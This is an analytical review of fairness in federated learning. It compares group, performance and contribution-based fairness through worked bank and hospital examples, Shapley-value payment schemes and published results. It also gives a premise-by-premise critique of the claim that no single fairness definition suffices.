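Removing conflicts between clients would not narrow the gap between majority and minority customers at the two identical banks. *CRAFT*, which also removes conflicts, defines a conflict as a negative inner product between a client's update and the combined update, which means that the combined step would probably raise that client's loss. Two banks with the same customers send almost the same update, so the server finds no conflict, even if the interests of majority and minority customers are opposed inside each bank.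 In mFairFL, only the penalty could narrow the gap.

More recent methods differ in who sets the balance between accuracy and group fairness. *Learning Heterogeneous Performance-Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Learning* (2025) describes a method that learns the whole range of compromises for each client, so a bank can choose its own. This suits banks with different customers, but it also lets each bank decide how much unfairness its customers must accept.

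*Toward Fair Federated Learning under Demographic Disparities and Data Imbalance* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses a shared limit instead. Its method adds artificial records for under-represented combinations of group and outcome, and penalises differences between groups. To find its limit for the penalty, each client increases it until accuracy falls below a threshold, such as 99.5% of the original figure. The lowest limit that any client reports then applies to the whole federation. By that standard, the bank with 10% minority customers would reject a move from model X to model Y because its accuracy would fall from 92.5% to 89.8%, below the threshold of about 92.0%, and minority customers at both banks would keep the 30% error rate.

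## When reward for contribution conflicts with the other two

When the shared model is the reward, collaborative fairness means that the largest contributor gets the best model, while performance fairness means that every institution gets an equally good one. A project cannot do both if contributions differ. The conflict with group fairness is less direct because it depends on what the project counts as a contribution.

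### Two hospitals with unequal data

Donahue and Kleinberg (2023), in *Fairness in model-sharing games*, compare the first two aims using two hospitals, one with less data than the other. If the smaller hospital has less data because it is poor, they consider it reasonable to aim for equal errors at both. If it has similar resources but made less effort to collect data, they consider it reasonable to give the other hospital a lower error. They call the first aim egalitarian fairness, which is a form of performance fairness, and the second proportional fairness, which is collaborative fairness with contribution measured in records.

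Exact proportionality means that a hospital with c times as many records as another has 1/c of its error. If one hospital has 6 records and another has 20, the smaller one's error should be 3.33 times the larger one's. Equal errors have a ratio of 1, so two hospitals with different numbers of records cannot have errors that are both equal and exactly proportional, unless the model makes no errors.

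Donahue and Kleinberg's formal definition is looser. If hospital i has no more records than hospital j, it requires

errᵢ ≤ α·(nⱼ/nᵢ)·errⱼ

With α = 1, the definition caps the smaller hospital's error at the proportional level but allows it to be lower. Equal errors therefore satisfy it, even though the paper's introduction describes the two aims as incompatible. But this looser version is of little use to a hospital that wants a reward for its extra work, because it doesn't guarantee the larger contributor any advantage.

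### When joining pays

To calculate the errors, Donahue and Kleinberg use a simple task in which each hospital estimates an average for its own population, such as the number of coronavirus cases a day in its town. The true averages differ between towns, and daily counts fluctuate around them. The shared model is the average of the hospitals' estimates, weighted by their numbers of records, as in federated averaging. Hospital j's expected squared error is then

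errⱼ = μ/N + σ²·[Σ nᵢ² + (Σ nᵢ)²]/N²

Both sums run over the other hospitals, and N is the total number of records. μ is the variance of the noise in a single record, and σ² is the variance of the true averages across towns. The first term falls as the hospitals add records. The second term is the error from using data about other towns, and it is larger for a small hospital because the others' data make up most of the average.

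Donahue and Kleinberg set μ to 10 and σ² to 1, gave the smaller hospital 6 records, and varied the size of the larger one. The table adds each hospital's error when it trains alone, which is μ/nⱼ.

| Records at larger hospital | Smaller hospital alone | Smaller hospital, shared model | Larger hospital alone | Larger hospital, shared model | Ratio of shared-model errors | Ratio of records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
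| 20 | 1.67 | 1.57 | 0.500 | 0.491 | 3.19 | 3.33 |
| 30 | 1.67 | 1.67 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| 40 | 1.67 | 1.73 | 0.250 | 0.251 | 6.89 | 6.67 |

When the larger hospital has 20 records, both hospitals gain by joining. At 30, neither gains nor loses. At 40, both do worse than they would alone, so the arrangement fails individual rationality.

Donahue and Kleinberg prove that if a federation with one shared model is individually rational, no smaller client has more than its proportional share of error. They calculate how large the bigger client must be for the smaller one's error to exceed that share, and show that a client that large would prefer to leave.

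With only two hospitals, the error formula leads to a stronger result. If they have n and m records, both gain from joining when

1/n + 1/m > 2σ²/μ

and both lose when the left side is smaller. If the hospitals differ in size, their errors are exactly proportional only when the two sides are equal, as they are at 6 and 30 records. Under this kind of averaging, then, two unequal hospitals get exactly proportional errors only when neither benefits from the project. This makes sense, because training alone already gives them errors in inverse proportion to their records.

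A consortium could still impose exact proportionality by giving the smaller hospital a worse model. At 20 records, it would have to raise that hospital's error from 1.57 to 1.64. This would remove about 70% of the smaller hospital's gain from joining without improving the larger hospital's model.

Equal performance puts the larger hospital at a disadvantage instead. If the server gave the two hospitals' estimates equal weight, both would have an error of 1.04. Minimax fairness leads to the same weighting. The smaller hospital's error would fall from 1.67 to 1.04, but the larger one's would be about twice what it could achieve alone. If the larger hospital then left, the smaller one's error would return to 1.67. A voluntary consortium could not make the larger hospital stay, though a health ministry might be able to.

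Personalisation reduces the conflict. Donahue and Kleinberg also consider giving each hospital its own weighted average, with the weights that minimise its error. With 6 and 20 records, the hospitals' errors are 1.00 and 0.44, and both do better than with the shared model. Neither can do worse than it would alone, because each can always give its own estimate all the weight. However, the smaller hospital's error is still more than twice the larger one's.

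Donahue and Kleinberg also prove a limit on this inequality for both the shared and the personalised versions. If the largest client has c times μ/σ² records, no client's error can be more than 2c + 1 times another's. Here μ/σ² is 10 and the larger hospital has 20 records, so c is 2 and the limit allows one hospital's error to be five times the other's, which is far from equal performance.

These results cover averages and, with enough records, linear regression. Donahue and Kleinberg count records without judging their quality, and they assume that each hospital cares only about its own error.

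### Degrees of inequality

Some reward schemes let a consortium choose a point between equal and proportional rewards, as the earlier formula for unequal models does with the number ρ. *Collaborative Machine Learning with Incentive-Aware Model Rewards* (2020) shows that lowering ρ from 1 raises the reward of every client below the top that has contributed something. In the earlier example with banks A, B and C, bank C's model is 64.4% accurate at ρ = 1, 72.8% at ρ = 0.5 and 86% at ρ = 0, while banks A and B stay at 86%. *A Ratio-Based Shapley Value for Collaborative Machine Learning* (2025) scores contributions by relative instead of absolute improvement but keeps the same formula, so the consortium still has to choose ρ.

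Lin, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Fair yet Asymptotically Equal Collaborative Learning*, propose a different compromise, in which larger contributors get improvements sooner. They worry that proportional rewards make the rich richer and discourage clients with fewer resources from taking part. Their method is for projects that collect data continuously, such as hospitals that add scans over several months, and it has two phases:

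1. The server estimates each client's Shapley value from how closely its updates align with everyone's combined update. It stops when the estimates settle down.
2. In each later round, the server draws some of the clients at random, with better odds for larger contributors. Those clients receive the latest model, train it and return their updates. The others keep an older version until the server draws them.

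If ψᵢ is client i's estimated contribution, its probability in each draw is

exp(ψᵢ/β) / Σ exp(ψⱼ/β)

The consortium sets β, and a smaller β favors clients with higher scores more strongly. If one client scores 0.02 and another 0.01, the first is about 22,000 times as likely to be drawn at β = 0.001, 2.7 times as likely at β = 0.01, and 1.1 times as likely at β = 0.1. Because every client has some chance of being drawn, Lin and colleagues can prove that, under certain conditions, all of them eventually reach an equally good model.

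They tested the method on 30 simulated clients and added noise to between 0% and 90% of each client's records. The table shows results for two of their five datasets, one of handwritten digits and one of images of tissue related to colorectal cancer. The correlation is between the noise in a client's data and the client's loss during training, so a higher correlation means clients with cleaner data got better models. The spread is the standard deviation of clients' accuracy during training, in percentage points.

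| β | Digits: correlation | Digits: spread | Tissue: correlation | Tissue: spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/350 | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.32 |
| 1/150 | 0.65 | 0.22 | 0.56 | 0.14 |
| 1/100 | 0.71 | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| 1/50 | 0.64 | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| 1/10 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

As β rises, the clients' results become more equal, and the link between contribution and reward eventually disappears. Lin and colleagues recommend values between these extremes. But the spreads in clients' results are all below one percentage point. At β = 1/100 on the digits, where the correlation between contribution and reward is highest, clients typically differ by about a tenth of a point. The compromise seems to sacrifice little partly because correlation does not measure the size of a reward. A bank reluctant to help its competitors would probably not be satisfied with such a small lead.

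Clients with poorer data did well. On the tissue images, the worst-served client averaged 29.8% accuracy over training, compared with 25.0% under federated averaging and 13.1% for the worst client training alone. The best-served clients also improved, which Lin and colleagues take as evidence that including clients with poorer data is worthwhile for everyone.

The eventual equality matters less in medicine than it might elsewhere, because a patient diagnosed using last month's model gets no benefit from next month's. The draw also determines which clients contribute updates, not only which receive the model. If a hospital scores low because its patients are unusual, the server will draw it less often, and those patients will have less influence on the model. Lin and colleagues varied the quality of clients' data in these tests, not the kinds of people the data described, so the results do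 not show how much this matters.

### Equal models and unequal payments

Money can reward a large contributor without making anyone's model worse. Nguyen, Low and Jaillet (2022), in *Trade-off between Payoff and Model Rewards in Shapley-Fair Collaborative Machine Learning*, design payments for a consortium that has no outside buyer for its model. All n clients get the best model, and client i receives

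n·φᵢ − v(N)

where φᵢ is its Shapley value and v(N) is the value of the model that they train together. A negative result means that the client pays.

One way to understand the formula is that each client first pays the full value of the model, v(N), into a common pool, as if it had contributed nothing. It then gets back n times its Shapley value, because n clients use the model it helped to improve. The Shapley values add up to v(N), so the net payments add up to zero. A client pays on balance if its contribution is below average and receives money if it is above average.

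In the three-bank example, A and B have Shapley values of 15 and C has 6, and the shared model is worth 36 points. C therefore pays the value of 18 points, and A and B receive 9 each. Suppose a point of accuracy is worth $10,000 to every bank. C pays $180,000, but its accuracy rises from 56% to 86%, which is worth $300,000. A and B each receive $90,000 and gain 6 points of accuracy. All three are better off than they would be alone, and C's customers get the same model as the other banks' customers.

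This removes the clash between proportional reward and equal models, but only if C can pay. When a client's budget is too small, Nguyen and colleagues reduce both its payment and the quality of its model. If C could spend only $90,000, its model would be 77% accurate. With no budget, it would get a 68% accurate model, based solely on how much its data improve the other banks' models. C's low contribution would then also disadvantage its customers, as it does in schemes that reward banks with unequal models.

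An outside subsidy could prevent this. Nguyen and colleagues tested their scheme with five parties that held images of different handwritten digits. When no party had any money, each still got a better model than its own. When one party was given a budget, its model improved, and so did the models of three others, which used the money it paid them to buy more from the rest. A public grant to one poor hospital might therefore help several of its partners, although nobody has tried this with hospitals.

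The formula also requires an exchange rate between accuracy and money, which Nguyen and colleagues assume is the same for every party. Lin and colleagues object that nobody knows the exact monetary value of a model update. They add that if payment comes only after training, clients must join without knowing when they will be paid or how much. A single exchange rate also does not account for competition. *Adaptive incentive for cross-silo federated learning* (2023) redistributes payoffs between organisations because a shared model can help their competitors take business from them. If C's better model attracted customers from A, a payment based only on accuracy might not cover A's loss.

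*Welfare and Fairness Dynamics in Federated Learning* (Travadi, Peng and colleagues, 2023) includes the costs of collecting data, training and communication, which the contribution scores described earlier leave out. After each round, its method adds up all the clients' gains, subtracts their costs, and divides the profit in proportion to contribution. Suppose one hospital gains $100,000 and another $20,000, each spends $30,000, and they contribute equally. The total profit is $60,000, so the first hospital pays the second $40,000 to leave each with $30,000.

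However, Travadi and colleagues combine these payments with the permanent removal of some clients. If the server considered only total profit, it would keep the clients whose own gains cover their costs and remove the second hospital, even though that hospital made half the contribution. Travadi and colleagues recognise that this aim can conflict with choosing clients fairly.

Payments also do not make a shared model equally accurate for every participant. In Donahue and Kleinberg's first case, the smaller hospital's error under the shared model is more than three times the larger one's. Paying the larger hospital for its data would add to the smaller hospital's disadvantage. Payments can settle what the hospitals owe each other, but their patients would still get predictions of unequal quality.

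### One bank, two scores

Patients and customers hardly appear in these calculations. *Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (2022) observes that profit-sharing methods mainly aim to improve cooperation between clients. It calls for more research on how clients' behaviour during training affects the model's fairness, for example to patients from different places.

A consortium can calculate a Shapley value for any measure of quality, and the choice of measure can reverse which member scores higher. Suppose a national bank and a community bank train a credit model together, and the community bank has most of the minority customers. The invented figures below show the improvement over a basic starting model, in percentage points. The last column shows how much training lowers the error rate for the worst-served group.

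| Who trains the model | Gain in accuracy | Reduction in worst-group error |
|---|---|---|
| National bank alone | 30 | 2 |
| Community bank alone | 10 | 10 |
| Both | 32 | 12 |

On accuracy, the community bank adds 10 points if it comes first and 2 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 6 out of 32, or 19% of the credit. On worst-group error, with no change in either bank's data or behaviour, it reduces the error by 10 points in either order, so its Shapley value is 10 out of 12, or 83%.

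Under Nguyen and colleagues' formula, the choice of measure also determines which bank pays. If the measure is accuracy, the community bank pays the national bank the value of 20 points, but if it is worst-group error, the community bank receives the value of 8 points. A consortium could use both measures and add the results, because the Shapley value is linear. If a point of accuracy is worth $10,000, the community bank breaks even when the consortium values a point of worst-group error at $25,000. The community bank pays if that price is lower, and the national bank pays if it is higher. The Shapley value does not determine the right price, so the banks or a regulator would have to set it.

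Reward for contribution therefore need not conflict with group fairness. The conflict arises when a consortium rewards accuracy alone, which is the usual practice in research. *Fairness-Aware Federated Learning with Trajectory Shapley Value*, for example, lists accuracy and loss on the server's fixed validation set as possible measures. If minority customers make up 10% of that set, a client that lowers their error rate by 10 points and changes nothing else raises overall accuracy by only one point.

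Including group fairness in the score requires a validation set with group labels and enough people in each group, and the server often has neither. The fairness measure also has to be hard to exploit. If a consortium pays clients to narrow the gap in approval rates, a client can earn money by pushing the model toward refusing everybody. Worst-group error is safer, because making the model worse for the better-off groups does not lower it. *Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning* (2025) addresses this kind of problem with indices that show when an evaluation or audit encourages clients to game it and when it encourages real improvement.

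The form of the reward still matters. Suppose a bank's past lending was biased and its updates widen the gap between groups. Paying the bank less would give it a reason to correct its data, but giving it a worse model would harm its customers, including the minority customers the new score is meant to help.

### Do accuracy scores predict fairness scores?

If the clients that contributed most to accuracy also contributed most to group fairness, a consortium could safely reward accuracy alone. In *Beyond performance-wise Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning*, Balazs Pejo tested this on simulated federations of 4 and 20 clients. He ranked the clients by their effect on accuracy and again by their effect on the demographic parity gap. He then compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings, and about 0 for unrelated ones.

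For the Adult census records, the groups were women and men. CIFAR-10 contains pictures of animals and vehicles, so Pejo made an artificial group by turning 5% of the images in each category grey. He ran every experiment five times and calculated contributions both with an approximate Shapley value and by leaving out one client at a time.

| Dataset | Clients | Clients' data | Correlation, approximate Shapley value | Correlation, leaving one out |
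|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 4 | Similar | −0.15 | 0.00 |
| Adult | 4 | Different | −0.16 | −0.05 |
| Adult | 20 | Similar | 0.00 | −0.07 |
| Adult | 20 | Different | −0.04 | −0.21 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 | Similar | −0.01 | 0.06 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 | Different | −0.10 | 0.05 |
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | Similar | 0.00 | −0.13 |
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | Different | 0.01 | −0.04 |

Pejo concludes that the scores are largely independent and that accuracy alone is an inadequate basis for rewards. He warns that rewarding only accuracy could penalise clients that are essential to the model's fairness or robustness.

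A conflict between accuracy and fairness would appear as a strongly negative correlation, with the clients most useful for accuracy doing the most harm to fairness. Low correlations are not evidence of such a conflict. A correlation near zero means that if a reward for accuracy also benefits the clients that improve fairness, it does so by chance. This is still a reason to measure both, but it is a weaker finding than the two-bank example, where the scores rank the banks in opposite orders.

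The eight rows of results also provide limited evidence. In four of them, the clients had similar data, so differences between their scores were mostly due to chance. On CIFAR-10, the model treated grey and coloured images almost equally throughout, so clients had little room to improve fairness. Only the two Adult rows with different data across clients include both real demographic groups and a reason for clients' scores to differ. Even in those rows, the model had learned most of the task in the first round, which Pejo excluded from the scores.

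With four clients, chance alone can produce large correlations. If the two rankings were unrelated and each correlation were an average over five independent runs, the standard error would be about 0.26 with 4 clients and 0.10 with 20. So the results for 4 clients are consistent with a moderate relationship in either direction, while those for 20 clients make a strong positive relationship unlikely, at least on these datasets.

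Random error in the scores would also push the correlations toward zero. Geimer and colleagues found that a client's estimated contribution can change considerably with the rule for combining updates, so some of the apparent independence may be noise. Pejo's two scoring methods also sometimes gave different results. A more convincing test would use real institutions with different populations and first check that each score stays similar when recalculated.

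### A loop that nobody seems to have measured

Taik and colleagues fear that contribution-based rewards make the problem worse over time for institutions that serve minorities. A clinic with unusual patients gets a low score because its data improve overall accuracy very little. It then receives less money or a worse model, and may contribute less or leave. The shared model then learns less about people like its patients and becomes less useful to the clinic, which has even less reason to take part. Taik and colleagues call this collaboration bias.

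Such a loop could develop within a single training run under Xu and Lyu's reputation scheme, because the server compares each update with a total that already gives more weight to clients with high reputations. Suppose two banks always send identical updates and a third always sends one in an unrelated direction. If all three start with equal reputations, the similarity scores in the first round are 0.89 for the first two banks and 0.45 for the third. The third bank's share of the total reputation falls, so its update gets less weight in the next round and matches the total less well. This continues until the server removes the third bank, even if it has been honest and its customers are the ones the model has been trained on least.

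Real updates change from round to round, so the decline may not be this steady. A different score could also reverse the loop. If the consortium paid for reductions in worst-group error, the clinic could earn more than its partners and have more to spend on data.

Some evidence supports separate parts of the loop. Xu and Lyu's server removed honest clients in simulations, and Donahue and Kleinberg's table includes a case in which a small hospital would do better to leave. But Taik and colleagues describe the whole loop without measuring it, and a search found no studies that measure it. Lin and colleagues also assume that poor rewards discourage weaker clients, but their clients were simulated and could not decide to leave.

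To measure the loop, researchers would have to follow real consortia for several years and record each member's score and reward, whether it stayed, and the model's error rates for each group. They would also need similar consortia that rewarded all members equally for comparison, since institutions also leave for other reasons, such as a lack of staff. Even then, they might miss the worst-affected institutions. Kuo and colleagues found that organisations prefer partners of similar size, so a small clinic may never join a consortium that could give it a low score.

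## The argument against a single definition, premise by premise

Collaboration bias is one of several harms that lead Taik and colleagues to conclude that no single definition of fairness is enough for federated learning. They argue for this conclusion in a few paragraphs, with one example from banking. Some of their claims are much stronger than others, and parts of the argument need repair.

### The fraud-detection example

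In the example, several banks train a shared fraud model. Performance fairness might require the model to work well at every bank. Because the banks serve different people, it also matters whether the model works equally well for the demographic groups within each bank. The banks also have competing interests, so if they are equally powerful, they may want collaborative fairness. Taik and colleagues argue that pursuing only one of these aims could undermine the others: maximising global performance may mostly benefit the larger banks, enforcing group fairness within each bank may lower global accuracy, and rewarding contribution may penalise banks that serve minority populations.

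Set out as premises, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. A shared model can harm several parties, including the banks, their customers and particular groups of customers.
2. A project is fair only if it takes account of the harm to each of these parties.
3. Performance fairness, group fairness and collaborative fairness each cover only one kind of harm.
4. Improving a project on one definition can make it worse on another.
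5. So meeting any one of the definitions is not enough to make a project fair.

The conclusion follows from premises 1 to 3 even if the definitions never conflict. Premise 4 is a reply to anyone who still hopes that pursuing one definition will also reduce the other harms.

Premise 2 is a moral claim, and the easiest to reject. A consumer advocate might say that only customers can suffer unfairness here, and that disputes between banks over rewards are ordinary business. Taik and colleagues come close to this view when they class the control of free-riders as robustness, and when they refer to a "so-called" collaborative fairness mechanism in the bank example. But if collaborative fairness isn't a kind of fairness, it can't be one of three partial views of fairness. They could drop it and base the argument on the other two definitions. It seems better to keep it, because honest clients do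 have a complaint against free-riders.

The example also contains two slips. Its first conflict concerns overall accuracy, not performance fairness. Ordinary federated averaging already optimizes for global performance, and researchers devised performance fairness to correct the resulting bias toward large clients. That bias is a reason to want performance fairness, not evidence that it conflicts with anything. The conflict between local group fairness and global accuracy has a similar limitation because accuracy isn't one of the three definitions, which leaves the warning about contribution-based rewards as the only conflict between two definitions.

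The passage's other slip is to present collaborative fairness as a way to ensure that no bank deliberately degrades performance for the others. Earlier in the paper, Taik and colleagues define collaborative fairness as reward in proportion to contribution, which is different from protection against sabotage. A bank that joins with worthless data sabotages nobody, but proportional reward would give it nothing. And refusing to reward a saboteur does not undo the damage to the model.

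Neither mistake defeats the argument, because real conflicts can replace the faulty ones. In the choice between models X and Y, for example, protecting the worst-served bank left minority customers with a 30% error rate.

### Omission, conflict and impossibility

People who say that one definition of fairness is not enough may mean that each definition omits something, that pursuing one can worsen results under another, or that no project can meet them all. The evidence for these claims varies widely.

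The formulas alone show that each definition omits something. Those for performance fairness and collaborative fairness contain no term for groups of customers, and the group criteria contain no term for what a bank contributed. *Beyond performance-wise Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* points out that "fairness" in this field can mean either how a consortium divides rewards or a statistical property of the trained model. Knowing whether the rewards are divided fairly does not tell us whether the model is fair, or vice versa.

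The field still lists these notions separately. The 2026 survey by Mukhtiar and colleagues lists client-level, group, performance, contribution and expectation fairness. It describes group fairness as equity among demographic groups of clients, which makes sense when the clients are phone owners. But when the clients are banks, the demographic groups are among their customers, whom this description leaves out.

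One real case is enough to show that pursuing one definition of fairness can worsen another, and the earlier comparisons supply several. It is harder to say how often this happens. Su and colleagues tested two methods designed only for group fairness, FairFed and FedFB, and measured how uneven performance was across clients, with zero as the best score.

| Dataset | Plain federated averaging | FairFed | FedFB |
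|---|---|---|---|
| Adult census records | 0.219 | 0.244 | 0.058 |
| COMPAS court records | 0.179 | 0.186 | 0.033 |
| Bank marketing | 0.147 | 0.164 | 0.067 |

FairFed made performance slightly less equal across clients on all three datasets, while FedFB made it much more equal. The figures for plain averaging come from a separate comparison in the same paper, so FairFed's small increases in inequality may mean little, but FedFB's improvements are too large to dismiss for that reason. Training for group fairness can evidently help or hurt equality between clients, depending on the method.

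In the other direction, FedMGDA+, a method designed only for equality between clients, left demographic parity gaps of 0.136 on COMPAS and 0.084 on the marketing data. mFairFL, which is designed for equality between groups as well as clients, had gaps of 0.005 on each. The comparison shows that FedMGDA+ didn't address the gaps between groups, but not that it widened them, because Su and colleagues don't report the group gap for a model trained with no fairness aim.

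The definitions can sometimes be met together, and Taik and colleagues do not claim otherwise. They write that the definitions "may conflict", and they criticise researchers for treating them as mutually exclusive. Papadaki and colleagues proved that under some conditions the best model for the worst-off client is also the best for the worst-off group. In Su and colleagues' results, the usual order for adjusting clients' conflicting updates served every aim better than the reverse order. When the server reversed the order, the group gap on Adult rose from 0.012 to 0.027, the client gap rose from 0.036 to 0.064, and accuracy fell from 79.2% to 76.8%.

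However, some combinations of fairness definitions are impossible. Donahue and Kleinberg note that two hospitals with different amounts of data cannot have errors that are both equal and inversely proportional to the number of records they hold. But that result assumes that the model's accuracy is the only reward.

### What all three definitions leave out

Taik and colleagues trace much of the trouble to an "abstraction error", a term from *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019). Computer scientists learn to describe a system by its inputs and outputs and to ignore what surrounds it. Selbst and colleagues object that fairness and justice are properties of social and legal systems, such as employment and criminal justice, and that a model is only one component of such a system. In their view, it is therefore a mistake to call the model fair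 or unfair without looking at the rest of the system.

They describe five traps that follow from this error, three of which matter here. The framing trap is a failure to model the whole system in which fairness is supposed to hold. Their example is a tool that scores defendants' risk before trial. Its designers may guarantee that racial disparity stays below some limit if judges apply the recommended cut-offs, but some judges ignore the scores, and others depart from them in biased ways. The guarantee then fails even though the tool works as designed.

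A bank can fail in the same way. Suppose a fraud model wrongly flags 2% of honest payments from majority customers and 2% from minority customers. Analysts review the flags and release half of the majority customers' payments but only a quarter of the minority customers'. The bank then blocks 1% of one group's honest payments and 1.5% of the other's, so its final decisions fail a test of equal error rates even though the model passes it.

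The portability trap is reusing a solution in a setting it doesn't suit. A false positive from a résumé screen leads to an unnecessary interview, while one from a risk score can keep someone in jail, so the two tools may need different fairness criteria. The formalism trap is believing that mathematics can fully capture fairness, even though fairness is partly procedural, depends on context and remains open to political dispute.

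Narayanan (2025) takes the point further in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, asking whether a risk score used to detain people before trial would be just if it had no racial disparity. One could still object to locking people up for crimes they have not committed, or to a score that defendants cannot understand or challenge. He also gives an example close to fraud detection. In the 2010s the Dutch authorities used an automated system to accuse people of welfare fraud without giving them an adequate way to appeal, a problem that equal error rates would not have fixed. The scandal led the prime minister and the whole cabinet to resign.

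If these critics are right, a project could meet all three definitions and still be unfair, and adding more definitions may not solve the problem. The bank example does not support a conclusion that strong. But Narayanan probably overstates the case when he says that the statistical properties of algorithms tend to have "at best a nebulous relationship" with what happens to people. When a bank blocks payments automatically, a wrong flag harms the customer, so a difference in error rates is a difference in how often people are harmed. He does accept that fairness measures can work as diagnostics that alert people to discrimination in the wider system.

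### Three banks and four models

An invented example compares the three definitions. Banks A, B and C have 80%, 15% and 5% of all customers. Minority customers make up 5% of A's customers, 10% of B's and 70% of C's, so C has 39% of all minority customers. When each bank trains its own fraud model, A blocks 1.5% of honest payments, B blocks 4.8% and C blocks 6.0%. Together, the banks can train any of four models. Assume that all four catch the same frauds, that every customer makes the same number of payments, and that each customer's data is equally useful for training. The table shows the percentage of honest payments blocked, for majority customers and then for minority customers.

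| Model | Bank A | Bank B | Bank C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest overall error | 1 / 5 | 1 / 5 | 1 / 5 |
| Equal banks | 1.6 / 9.6 | 1.5 / 6.5 | 1.3 / 2.3 |
| Equal groups | 2 / 2 | 2 / 2 | 2 / 2 |
| Reward by data size | 1 / 5 | 4.2 / 7.2 | 2.2 / 6.2 |

The next table shows the average of each bank's two rates, weighted by its mix of customers. For example, C's average under the lowest-error model is 0.3 × 1% + 0.7 × 5% = 3.8%. The group gap is the minority rate minus the majority rate, in percentage points.

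| Model | Error at A | Error at B | Error at C | Error overall | Gap at A | Gap at B | Gap at C | Gap overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest overall error | 1.2 | 1.4 | 3.8 | 1.36 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.0 |
| Equal banks | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.00 | 8 | 5 | 1 | 4.7 |
| Equal groups | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0 |
| Reward by data size | 1.2 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 1.89 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4.3 |

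The lowest-error model does better for every bank than that bank could do alone. But C's error rate is more than three times A's, entirely because C has more minority customers, and the model blocks their payments five times as often as other customers' payments.

The equal-banks model removes the difference between banks but widens the overall gap between groups from 4.0 to 4.7 points. At A, it blocks 9.6% of minority customers' honest payments, up from 5%. A manager who saw only the three banks' error rates could not tell this model from the equal-groups model, because both give 2.0% at every bank.

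The equal-groups model satisfies both performance fairness and group fairness, but it wrongly blocks more honest payments overall than the lowest-error model. Out of a million honest payments, the banks would wrongly block 9,100 more from majority customers and 2,700 fewer from minority customers. Bank A would block 1.5% of honest payments if it trained alone but 2.0% if it joined, so the project fails individual rationality. If A left, B and C would lose access to 80% of the data.

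Rewarding the banks by data size keeps A in the project. The correlation between the banks' shares of the data and the accuracy of their models is above 0.999, which is almost perfect by Lyu and colleagues' measure of collaborative fairness. Every bank still does better than it would alone. But compared with the lowest-error model, both groups at B and C have more payments blocked and nobody at A has fewer.

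Each fairness definition therefore ranks a different model or pair of models first, and none ranks the model with the fewest errors first. The figures are invented, so they show only that such conflicts are possible, not how often real banks would face them.

### A weighted sum is one definition

Engineers often combine competing aims in a weighted sum. For example, a project could minimise overall error plus penalties for the gap between banks and the gap between groups. This single formula would take account of several parties. So if "no single definition" means that no single formula can cover more than one concern, the claim is wrong.

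Choosing the weights is a problem because they can determine which model wins. One possible score is the overall error plus w times the sum of two gaps, the difference between the highest and lowest bank error rates and the overall group gap. Lower scores are better. The lowest-error model has gaps of 2.6 and 4.0, so it scores 1.36 + 6.6w. The equal-groups model has no gaps, so it scores 2.00 whatever the weight. The lowest-error model wins at w = 0.05, with 1.69 against 2.00, but the equal-groups model wins at w = 0.10, with 2.00 against 2.02.

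A weight of 0.05 means that removing one point of either gap is worth 500 more wrongly blocked payments in every million, and a weight of 0.10 makes it worth 1,000. The banks' data cannot show which weight is right. Selbst and colleagues say that mathematics alone cannot decide between irreconcilable definitions, and that the social context must determine the choice. Narayanan likewise calls the proper strength of a fairness intervention a question of values that people have to settle politically. A project that sets the weight in its code without disclosing it makes this choice for its customers without giving them a say.

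The formula also needs the separate measurements as inputs, so a project that recorded only the error rate at each bank could not calculate the score. A weighted sum can therefore replace three definitions with one when the project chooses a model, but the project still has to take all the same measurements. The argument by Taik and colleagues requires only that none of the three existing definitions is enough, and a formula built from all three does not contradict that.

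### A definition that takes priority

Legislators might also rank the definitions instead of weighting them. For example, if the law capped the gap between groups at one percentage point at every bank, only the equal-groups model of the four would comply. Group fairness alone would then seem to determine which model to choose.

But the priority rule settles so much only because the case has just four models. A model that wrongly blocked 6% of both groups' payments would also comply, and the banks would need another standard to choose the one that wrongly blocks 2%. A priority rule narrows the choice and leaves the rest to other considerations. If exact equality had absolute priority, the rule would even rank rates of 2% and 2% above rates of 1% and 1.5%, although the second pair is better for both groups.

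Discrimination law seldom works like this. Selbst and colleagues point out that it is mainly about procedure, whereas machine learning's definitions of fairness are mainly about outcomes. An employer may lawfully dismiss someone for poor work but not because of race, though the person loses the job either way. US regulators have a guideline that one group's selection rate should be at least 80% of another's. Computer scientists often treat this as a definition of fairness, but in law it is only the first step. A court then asks whether the employer's test is job-related and consistent with business necessity, and then whether the employer refused an equally effective but less discriminatory alternative. A bank that met a numerical limit would therefore have answered only one of several legal questions.

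Legal priorities also change, as US credit rules did in July 2026. Selbst and colleagues hold that fairness and discrimination are inherently open to dispute, and they warn that writing a single definition into code means taking a side.

Still, a legal priority can ease some conflicts. Bank A's threat to leave depends on the 1.5% error rate it could reach alone. If the cap applied to A whether or not it joined, A would also have to narrow the gap in its own model, and its error rate might then rise above 2%. In that case A would gain by staying. So the objection is partly right. A strong rule on group fairness, applied to every bank, could also help hold the consortium together, but the banks would still have to decide how to divide the benefits.

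### Separate models and cash payments

The conflicts in the three-bank case seem most severe when the banks can exchange only a shared model. Personalised models and cash payments are each a way to avoid that restriction.

Personalisation can remove A's reason to leave, as it did for Donahue and Kleinberg's hospitals, but it does not ensure equal error rates across banks or narrow a gap between groups. Suppose the banks wanted C's personalised model to match A's overall error rate of 1.2%, with the rate for majority customers still at 1%. C would have to cut its error rate for minority customers from 5% to about 1.3%. Minority customers at A, whose error rate would still be 5%, would then have good reason to demand the same treatment.

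Transfers between the banks can leave all three better off than training alone. Suppose each wrongly blocked payment costs a bank $10, and the banks adopt the equal-groups model. Compared with training alone, B and C together save $62,000 per million payments and A loses $40,000, so the consortium gains $22,000. B and C could compensate A for its loss, and the three banks could share the net gain in proportion to their data.

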